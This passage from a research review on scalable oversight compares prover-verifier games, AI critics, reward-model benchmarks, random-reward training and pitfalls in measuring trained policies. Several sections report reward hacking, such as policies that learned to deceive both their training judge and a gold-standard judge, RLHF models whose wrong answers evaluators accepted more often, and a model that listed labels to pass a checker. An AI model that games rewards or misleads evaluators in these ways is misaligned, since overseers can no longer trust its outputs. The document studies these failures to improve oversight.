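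Training for correctness alone produced the most accurate prover. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives its accuracy as 80%, compared with 60% for the game. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a legibility tax. But the prover trained only for correctness began solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged its work less accurately and more slowly than the original model's. The game's helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and its solutions ended up as easy to check as the original model's.

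People also found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds, although this comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. Training became unstable when the verifier had 10,000 times less pretraining compute than the prover, and when the two were the same size, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard for people to check.

In one variant the prover was assigned no role and its only reward was the verifier's score, as in RLHF with a learned reward model. The experimenters trained it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then retrained the verifier using the answer key and the solutions that had fooled it, and repeated the process. In later rounds the prover generally needed more training to fall below 20%, and against some of the larger verifiers it eventually failed to do so within 8,000 steps. Repeated retraining can thus make a learned judge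 more robust, but here it required the correct answers. People's ability to check the solutions did not improve significantly.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. They first trained a solver for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. The translator loses reward for changing the solver's answer or for writing a convincing version of a wrong solution. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game and 9.6% for the original model.

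The preserved accuracy follows almost directly from the design, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test whether people can check the translations more easily, and observed only that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. They note that the ordinary prover could not reason privately before writing its solution, which may explain much of its low score.

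### Critics that help people find errors

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. People shown these critiques found about 50% more flaws. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the critiques people wrote with assistance valid, compared with 73% of those written without it, so people were not just accepting whatever the model suggested.

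If reviewers reject a misleading summary only when they find its intended flaw, assistance would cut false acceptances from 73% to 55%. Youden's index would then rise by 0.18, provided that reviewers did not also reject sound summaries more often. The test on misleading summaries cannot show whether they would, and it did not involve training a model on the reviewers' judgments.

To estimate the value of critiques as a training signal without doing the training, Saunders and colleagues sampled two answers to the same question and kept the one with the less serious flaw, according to a critique that a person had checked. They compared this choice with one based on the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. Always choosing the better of two answers would win 75% of comparisons with an ordinary sample, ignoring ties, and choosing at random would win 50%. Comparing answers to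 the same question also avoids the pooling problem that affects *J* and the MCC.

On summaries, the model's own estimate worked better than the critiques, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew. The models apparently detected problems that they did not describe in their critiques. On two of the synthetic or multiple-choice tasks, the critiques worked better. Saunders and colleagues therefore found no general rule about how much of a model's knowledge its critiques reveal.

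In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then ranked critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used its scores to train CriticGPT. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, who took a median of about 50 minutes per program. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

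CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs. Reviewers who started from its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did alone. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, so assistance could apparently correct the kind of labels developers train on.

Neither paper reports using assisted judgments to train the model that does the task. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to write summaries by imitating human examples. McAleese and colleagues list contributions concerning the critic and its use by reviewers, but not a code-writing model trained on the assisted reviews. Finding more bugs should give a code-writing model better feedback, but reviewers who believe in invented bugs would also penalise correct programs. Measuring which effect is larger would require training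 a model on the reviews.

### The training experiments compared

Only the book summarisation experiment in the table trained a reward model on people's judgments, used it to train a policy for the task itself, and then had better-informed people rate the policy's work. The critic for programs also learned from people through a reward model, but its task was to assist reviewers. In many of the other experiments, the judge or supervisor was a model that had learned from correct answers.

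| Method | Judge or supervisor | Reward model? | What was trained | What was scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Program that splits questions | No | Question-answering model | Its accuracy |
| Recursive book summarisation | People who saw only the model's input | Yes | Summariser | Ratings by people who had read the book; automatic tests |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Small model trained on correct answers | Only as a student on one task | Larger student | Student accuracy |
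| Weak-to-strong with debate | Four small models trained on debates and correct answers | No | Larger student | Student accuracy |
| Prover-verifier game | Small verifier trained on correct answers | Yes, the verifier, combined with the answer key | Prover and verifier | Prover accuracy; people's ability to check solutions |
| Decoupled prover-verifier game | Small verifier trained on correct answers | Yes, for the translator, combined with the answer key | Solver, translator and verifier | Accuracy; agreement with the solver |
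| Critiques of summaries | People assisted by a critic | No | Critic and summariser, by imitation | Flaws people found; critique quality |
| Critiques of programs | People ranking critiques | Yes, for the critic | Critic | Bugs caught; critique quality |
| Debaters trained alongside their judge | Claude 2 model trained on correct answers | A preference model, later found unnecessary | Debaters and judge | Judge accuracy |
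| Debaters trained against a fixed judge | GPT-4-Turbo tuned on human verdicts | No | Debaters | Judge accuracy; win rate |
| Debate on MATH problems | Llama 3.1 8B or a copy of the policy's starting model | No | Proposer and critic | Proposer accuracy; judge accuracy |
| Debate on harder competition problems | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | No | Proposer and critic | Proposer accuracy; judge's MCC |

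## Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

When people are the judges, a reward model usually has to stand in for them during training, and the policy can learn only what the reward model has learned from their labels. Developers normally check a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for which the better answer is known. This check is easy to run, and it would be enough if more accurate reward models reliably produced better policies.

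Researchers have doubted for some time that a more accurate reward model gives a better policy. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found in its experiments that the best language models came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still describes the link between accuracy and policy performance as poorly understood.

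### One benchmark, two uses

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most of the benchmark, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so random scoring gets 25%. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness for best-of-N selection and for training.

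In a test of selection, 113 reward models each picked the answer they rated highest out of 16, for questions from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not trained on preferences. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Selection and training used different sets of tasks, so the last two columns below are not comparable.

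| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu-based, labels deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu-based, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

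The nine reward models in the top row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies finished within 1.2 points of each other. In this group, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.71 between benchmark and best-of-16 scores and −0.26 between benchmark and policy scores. With only nine runs, a correlation of −0.26 is no evidence of a relationship. Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark and policy scores is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model. An apparently strong link between accuracy and training results can therefore depend on including one reward model that is too poor to use in practice.

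The reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections, but the policies trained with them scored only 0.4 to 2.3 points above the starting model. Malik and colleagues found the same mismatch with training results on four other reward model evaluations, whose scores for these 17 reward models correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on RewardBench 2.

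### Why selection and training diverge

A reward model that ranks 16 answers slightly better will pick slightly better answers. In training, small differences in accuracy can have little effect because even a noisy reward adds up over many updates. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts this for random errors. Malik and colleagues also penalised the policy for drifting from the starting model, which limits how much any reward can change it. Tulu 3 8B DPO, a comparable model trained on the same preference data without a reward model, scored 60.3, so about 60 may be the limit for this model and data.

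The way they reported the results may hide some of the benefit of accuracy. For each reward model, they gave the best score that any intermediate version of the policy reached across several training settings. Two reward models whose policies peaked at the same score would therefore look the same, even if the less accurate one led to reward hacking soon after the peak and the more accurate one did not. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the larger benefit of debate appeared after the peak.

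Selecting among answers depends only on the order of their scores. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are, as Razin and colleagues showed with reward variance. During training, the reward model also has to score kinds of answers that the policy rarely or never wrote before training.

The correlation of 0.87 partly reflects the study's design. Malik and colleagues chose a weak model to write the answers because stronger models got too many of the 16 right, leaving the reward models little to choose between. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker link with selection. It tested whether reward models prefer answers that suit a particular user over equally competent answers that don't, then used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO training with a very small policy. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with selection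 results and 0.37 with training results.

Ma and colleagues believe their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will influence a policy, because two rival benchmarks had even lower correlations. But with six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Their narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy do not resolve this uncertainty, because they reflect the number of questions, not the number of reward models.

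### Matching the reward model to the policy

A fairly small mismatch undermined the Llama-based reward models. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and split text into tokens the same way, but different developers trained them differently afterwards. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the gap remained.

Another of their experiments suggests a possible cause. Reward models scored answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and slightly favoured text from the model they were based on or from its close relatives. Suppose a Llama-based reward model adds a small bonus for text that reads like Llama's. Hardly any of 16 answers by Tulu would get the bonus, so it would have little effect on which one is chosen. In training, though, the policy could get the bonus on every question by writing more like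 Llama, without improving its answers. With a Tulu-based reward model, the policy would have less to gain from changing its style, because it already writes like Tulu. Malik and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

They also trained only one policy, so a defect in the Llama-based reward models could explain their result. To show that the match between reward model and policy matters instead, someone would have to train a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model and find the opposite result. Such a reversal is plausible, because Razin and colleagues proved that the better of two reward models for one policy can be the worse one for another.

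A mismatch in prompts also made policies worse. Two reward models started from the right Tulu model but were trained on Skywork, a preference dataset whose prompts differed from those used to train the policy. Their benchmark scores were among the highest of the Tulu-based models, but their policies scored one to four points below those in the top row of the table. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy and prompts, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

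*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a measure of reward model accuracy that takes the policy into account. Training generally makes an answer less likely when its reward is below the policy's current average. Suppose the average is 0.6, and the reward model gives a good answer 0.3 and a bad one 0.4. The order is wrong, but training will discourage both answers, so the error does little harm. If the reward model instead gives them 0.7 and 0.8, training will encourage the bad answer more. The proposed measure counts only the second kind of error.

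The paper used 13 reward models to train each of four small language models, with three runs per combination. Another reward model, not used in training, provided the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with that improvement for any of the four policies, and some correlations were negative. Measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts led to a similar conclusion.

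### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Some reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict, so evaluators can check the reasons as well as the verdict. A reward model might prefer the correct answer to the lease question, "no," because it is shorter. It would be right about this pair, but the policy would learn to write short answers instead of looking for clause 31.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found two such reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy, and the reward rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

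To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues compared each reward model's reasons with a reference explanation of why the better answer is better. They call a right verdict spuriously correct if its reasons miss the deciding point of the reference. The fidelity score is the share of all verdicts that are right and also have matching reasons:

fidelity = label accuracy × (1 − spurious share of right verdicts).

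On HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with comments from human experts, RRM-32B judged 74.7% of pairs correctly, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts were spurious, so its fidelity was 30.6%. Qwen3-14B judged 74.1% correctly, and 40.0% of those verdicts were spurious, so its fidelity was 44.5%.

Lai and colleagues then trained their own reward models. They rewarded some for every correct verdict. They trained others with a method called R-Align, which rewarded a correct verdict only if a second model confirmed that the reasons matched the reference. The table gives each reward model's percentages on HelpSteer3 and the average score, over eight tests, of the Qwen3-8B policy trained with it. Before this training, the policy averaged 53.9.

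| Reward model | Label accuracy | Fidelity | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, unchanged | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

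Lai and colleagues report that, with RRM-32B included, the policy's average correlates at 0.37 with label accuracy and at 0.95 with fidelity. The contrast is just as large on the other two benchmarks. But these correlations rest on only about seven reward models, and RRM-32B strongly influences them. Using only the six rows above, the correlation is 0.81 with label accuracy and 0.90 with fidelity, and six points are too few to tell those apart. Fidelity also doesn't predict some of the smaller differences. Training the 14B model on verdicts lowered its fidelity by 4.4 points, yet the policy trained against it was slightly better.

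The evidence for checking reasons therefore consists of two results. Training with RRM-32B led to a collapse that label accuracy did not predict, and training on reasons produced the best policy at both sizes. Nearly all the policies' gains came from three tests of open-ended conversation. No policy finished meaningfully above its starting level on the mathematics and science tests.

The references have weaknesses too. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote them. For HelpSteer3 it merged the experts' comments, and for the other two benchmarks it justified the known label. It also judged whether a reward model's reasons matched the references, and human annotators who checked 53 of these judgments mostly agreed. A sound reason that differs from the reference still counts as spurious, but Lai and colleagues think this is rare because few of the strongest models' verdicts are marked spurious.

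Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, worked more directly from human reasons by splitting experts' comments on pairs of answers into separate points and measuring what share of them a model recovers. In one case, a user wanted advertisements with a limit of 100, which the experts took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3 checked the lengths. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer, but credited it for using emoji and for describing itself as under 100 characters.

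Training a reward model on verdicts alone reduced the share of human points it recovered from 25% to 21%, while training on verdicts and reasons raised it to 37%. After training on verdicts alone, 62% of the model's reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other, up from 18%. Both methods earned almost the same reward for right verdicts during training, so tracking verdicts alone would not have shown that the reasons were getting worse.

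Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with each reward model. The reason-checked reward model was more accurate, averaging 84.6% on two benchmarks compared with 80.3% for the other. The policy trained with it scored 69.1% on a creative writing test, compared with 62.0% for the other policy. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping error margins. In this case, the more accurate reward model did give a better policy, but the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from better reasons or better verdicts.

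### Similar agreement, different policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and had it rate answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those ratings, then used these models as judges in the training of three policies. The judges acted as reward models, with their own ratings as the reward.

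Some judges gave a rating immediately, while others reasoned first. Some of the reasoning judges had learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold standard using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard rating of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
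| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given marking criteria for each question | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, did not imitate the gold standard's | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold standard's | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold standard's | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

In every case the policy eventually earned close to the maximum reward from the judge that trained it. With the first three judges, the gold standard's ratings of the policies fell as training continued, which is reward hacking. The 4B judge that had imitated the gold standard's reasoning agreed with the gold standard no more closely than those three did, but the policies it trained earned far higher gold-standard ratings. Marking criteria written by the gold standard improved the 14B judge's agreement by two points but did not prevent the reward hacking.

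The agreement test could not have shown the difference, because its 738 answers came from ordinary language models, not from policies trained to score well with these judges.

Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had earned their high ratings by learning to deceive the gold-standard judge as well as the judge used to train them. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter policy outranked several much stronger models at creative writing. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to guard against the deception did not work. The ratings had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then quickly, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the effect.

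Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold standard's reasoning to train policies that the gold standard rates highly. But a judge that has learned to reason like the gold standard may also have acquired its blind spots along with its knowledge. If so, a policy that learns to fool the judge can also fool the gold standard. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers use several judges and retrain them on the answers that fool them.

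### From better labels to a better policy

These studies all varied the reward model, and none compared labels from two oversight methods, so their relevance to debate is indirect. But if debate makes a judge's labels more accurate, a reward model must still learn from those labels, and the policy trained on it can improve by more or less than the labels did, or even get worse.

More accurate labels may not improve the policy if the labels were already good enough. Suppose debate raises label accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the reward models trained on the two sets of labels both fall in the range where Malik and colleagues' policies came out about equal, the policies will hardly differ. On harder tasks the gain could matter much more. The three reward models with flipped labels scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on a benchmark where chance is about 25. The policies trained with them gained 2.3 points,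 stayed the same and lost 16 points, respectively. This resembles Rad and colleagues' prediction that training switches from improving the policy to making it worse at the point where verdicts carry no information. Overseers are most likely to be near that point on questions they can barely judge, which are the questions people propose debate for.

A more accurate reward model can also produce a worse policy. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, training the 8B reward model on verdicts raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the average score of the policy it was used to train fell from 58.1 to 57.6. That drop is small, but the policy's score on one set of mathematics problems fell by 6.5 points. Another risk is that developers may be able to afford debates on only some kinds of question. The reward model would then learn from accurate labels on prompts unlike those used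 to train the policy. Malik and colleagues' results with unfamiliar prompts suggest that this mismatch could do more harm than the extra accuracy does good.

Developers have a better chance of keeping the gain if they build the reward model from the same model as the policy, label the prompts that the policy will train on, and train the reward model on the reasons each answer is right or wrong. Debate may help with the last of these. Lai and colleagues say their method is limited by a shortage of good reference reasons, and a debate leaves a record of the arguments behind each verdict, which ordinary labelling doesn't keep. But the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment sometimes won votes by pointing to errors they had made up, so a developer would have to check the arguments before training a reward model on them.

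## What a trained policy's score leaves out

Users receive the policy's answers, so scoring those answers is the most direct test of an oversight method. But a policy can improve for reasons unrelated to the overseer's verdicts, and the scores can be wrong or leave out something important.

### Learning from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train ten small open models on mathematics problems, replacing the correct reward with progressively worse ones. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 300 updates.

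| Reward | What earned it | Gain on the MATH-500 test, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with wrong labels, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse under random and wrong rewards. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME competition, but on the 2025 competition, held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the ground truth changed accuracy by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

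One explanation for the gain is that training strengthened a useful habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and its other answers 28.0%. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, a rise to 90% would have added about eight points, so the increase in code use probably explains only part of the gain.

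In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability, in proportion to that probability. With a 20% limit, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Over many random updates, this may favour whatever the model already tends to write. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated bounds on this bias and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. They suggest instead that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model, because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

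In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

But contamination cannot be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in Llama models too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found them on synthetic arithmetic when they trained versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training. Random rewards raised one version's accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting point of 13.5%. A slightly earlier version gained only 4.3 points from random rewards, although correct rewards added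 79.5.

The two versions also responded differently when Mao and colleagues trained them on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for this difference, because the random rewards went to the same wrong answers in both cases. So the effect must also depend on what the model has already learned, though how it works is unsettled.

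### Three control runs

A rise in accuracy after debate training therefore doesn't show that the judge's verdicts taught the policy anything. To find out, an experimenter needs three more runs from the same starting model:

- A **random-reward run** shows how much the policy improves from training alone.
- An **unaided-judge run** shows what the judge's verdicts contribute without debate.
- A **ground-truth run** shows how much improvement the task and training set-up allow. If this run gains little, the experiment can't distinguish a good oversight method from a poor one.

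Suppose a policy starts at 60% accuracy and reaches 66% after training with random rewards, 70% with the unaided judge, 73% with debate and 78% with the ground truth. Debate training gained 13 points, but only the three points above the unaided judge's result are evidence for debate. The performance gap recovered is 72% if the baseline is the starting model, 58% if it is the random-reward run, and 38% if it is the unaided-judge run. These differences divide the credit only roughly, because an informative reward may also strengthen the same habits as a random one.

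The random rewards should be as frequent as the judge's. One way to do this is to shuffle the judge's verdicts among the answers to each question, which keeps the number of rewards per question but breaks their link with correctness. Even then, beating the random-reward run doesn't prove that the verdicts were accurate. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, wrong labels closed 35% of the gap between the random and ground-truth runs. Perhaps these labels rewarded the model for finishing its answer in a readable form.

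The untrained model's accuracy also needs checking. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported a much lower score for the untrained model than its developers or standardised tests did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the untrained model's properly measured accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, so much of the apparent gain from training came from adapting to that format. According to Gupta and Joshi, the way a program extracts the final answer can by itself shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

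Rad and colleagues' runs with a *J* of zero were in effect random-reward runs. They ended barely above the starting accuracy, so training alone did little for that model and task. This result can't serve as a control for another model, because the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points even among 12 versions of OLMo-2 from the later part of its training.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with an unaided judge and the ground truth, but not with random rewards. Comparing debate with the unaided judge is still informative, because the policies trained with each could both benefit from training alone. It is less clear why the policy trained by the unaided judge outperformed that judge, since some of the improvement may have come from training itself and not from the judge's verdicts.

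### When evaluators approve of wrong answers

Without an answer key, developers often measure a policy by how often people approve of its answers. This measure can be badly misleading, as Wen and colleagues found when they tested RLHF. In their study, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, which they could consult. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers then checked these judgments against an answer key or a full set of tests.

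The table compares the models before and after training. For the passages, one reward model had learned from general human preferences and the other from judgments of similar answers. In all three cases, correctness barely improved.

| | Passages, general reward model | Passages, task-specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
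| Verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

For programs, false acceptances could explain most of the rise in approval. If about 65% of the programs were wrong both before and after training, an increase of 18.3 percentage points in the share of wrong programs accepted would raise approval by about 12 points. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests, so they were not being careless. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

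In a re-examination on the ICLR Blogposts site, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found faults that could explain why the models learned to persuade. Wen and colleagues' program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer from the text. The reward model was given none of the story. The policy therefore could not find the right answer or earn reward for it, but it could learn to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues' copy of the policy chose the same option letter about 98% of the time.

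When the critics used a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the tests with people. They also found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task had been cut off, but they did not rerun that training. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. But a developer would normally make sure that the model was given the text it was answering questions about.

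The critics' objections weaken the case that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. They matter less for how to measure a policy, because the evaluators did approve of more answers from models that had barely improved, and anyone relying on approval alone would have reported progress. A sound outcome measure needs better information than the training judge had and must not be used in training. Using a stronger model as the judge may not be enough, since the policies in Liu and colleagues' study learned to deceive the gold-standard judge too.

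Even automatic checks can reward the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which models had to infer a rule from examples, but the checker tested only how the rule labelled those examples. On up to 74% of the hard problems, one model trained with reinforcement learning listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

### What an answer key cannot measure

Because experimenters need a reliable standard for judging answers, they tend to choose the tasks where oversight is least needed. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about Elasky and colleagues' experiments, explains that they chose code and logic because on other tasks they could not have told whether the reward labels were right. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics problems are also unlike some of the uses they have in mind for debate, such as summarising long documents, checking the work of coding agents and weighing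 competing values.

Tasks with answer keys also tend to be easier to judge. A judge can run a program or redo a calculation, but has no comparable way to check whether a research plan is wise. Success on mathematics therefore suggests that a method could work elsewhere, but doesn't show how much less accurate the judge would be. Researchers can test harder tasks by paying experts to mark a small sample of answers, as in the book summarisation study, but only if experts can still assess those tasks.

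Final-answer accuracy ignores faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and it also does not distinguish mistakes from lies among wrong ones. A policy may tell the tenant "yes" because it overlooked clause 31, or because it found the clause but had learned that the judge prefers "yes". Both answers are equally wrong, but only the second suggests that the policy might mislead people on other subjects.

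Wen and colleagues' results show that two models can be about equally accurate while one makes errors that are much harder to spot. Experimenters could measure this by asking evaluators who had no part in training to judge the policy's wrong answers. If the evaluators began to accept more of them, that would be a warning even if accuracy had not changed.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They used a version of a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. It did little better than guessing on their own trained model. This may be because the model did not represent its programs as wrong, in which case there was no deception to detect. Kenton and colleagues leave the question of whether debate training reduces deception to future work.

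A high average score is weak evidence of how a policy will behave in unfamiliar situations. Kenton and colleagues' validation problems, for example, were new to the policy but of the same kind as the training problems. A policy can also have a rare fault that barely changes its average on a test, such as the wrong answers to health questions that persisted in Brown and colleagues' experiment.

### Stopping points and repeated runs

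Researchers often report a policy's accuracy at its best checkpoint (a version saved during training). This practice can favour an unstable method.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 updates | 70% | 66% |
| After 200 updates | 76% | 70% |
| After 300 updates | 71% | 73% |
| After 400 updates | 64% | 73% |
| After 500 updates | 58% | 73% |
| Best checkpoint | 76% | 73% |
| Average over the five checkpoints | 67.8% | 71.0% |

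Method A's best checkpoint scores three points higher than Method B's, but identifying it requires an answer key that the method's intended users would not have. If A's reward keeps rising, a developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest reward gets the one with 58% accuracy. A developer who picks one of the five checkpoints at random gets higher accuracy with B on average.

Random measurement error makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the experimenter tests each on a different set of 1,000 questions. Each result has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the best of the 20 will on average be about 2.6 points too high. This bias is usually smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same questions, because their measurement errors tend to be correlated. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its accuracy on another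 removes the bias, but does not help users who have no answer key for either set.

A fair test uses a stopping rule that those users could follow, such as a fixed number of updates or a drop in approval from a second judge not used in training. The same restriction applies to the learning rate and other settings. Mao and colleagues' proof that random rewards carry no information about correctness holds only if every training decision, including when to stop and which run to keep, is independent of the answer key. An experimenter who uses the key to choose the learning rate lets correct answers influence the policy, even if the reward never uses them.

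Training settings can also bias a comparison between methods, as the lower learning rate for debate in Kenton and colleagues' experiment may have done. Using the same rate for both methods would not necessarily be fairer, because it might suit only one of them. Researchers could show how much the result depends on the settings by giving each method the same number of trial runs to find its own, and by publishing the whole accuracy curve for each setting tried.

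Several runs are necessary because an average can hide very different outcomes. Mao and colleagues found an average gain of 26.8 points across eight runs with random rewards. Four runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to the starting accuracy of 13.5%. A researcher who did only one run would have had about an even chance of seeing a large improvement or almost none.

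Reward hacking can be just as erratic. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, 5 of 10 otherwise identical training runs against a judge model collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. If each run has an even chance of collapsing, a team that trains three policies will see no collapse about one time in eight.

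## Should a benchmark of oversight include the reward model?

A benchmark that trains policies needs a way to turn verdicts into rewards. The simplest way is to use each verdict directly as the reward, as both 2026 debate-training studies did. Adding a reward model would bring the experiment closer to training on human feedback, but the reward model could succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the oversight method.

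The argument for including it has four premises:

1. Oversight methods should work when people are the judges.
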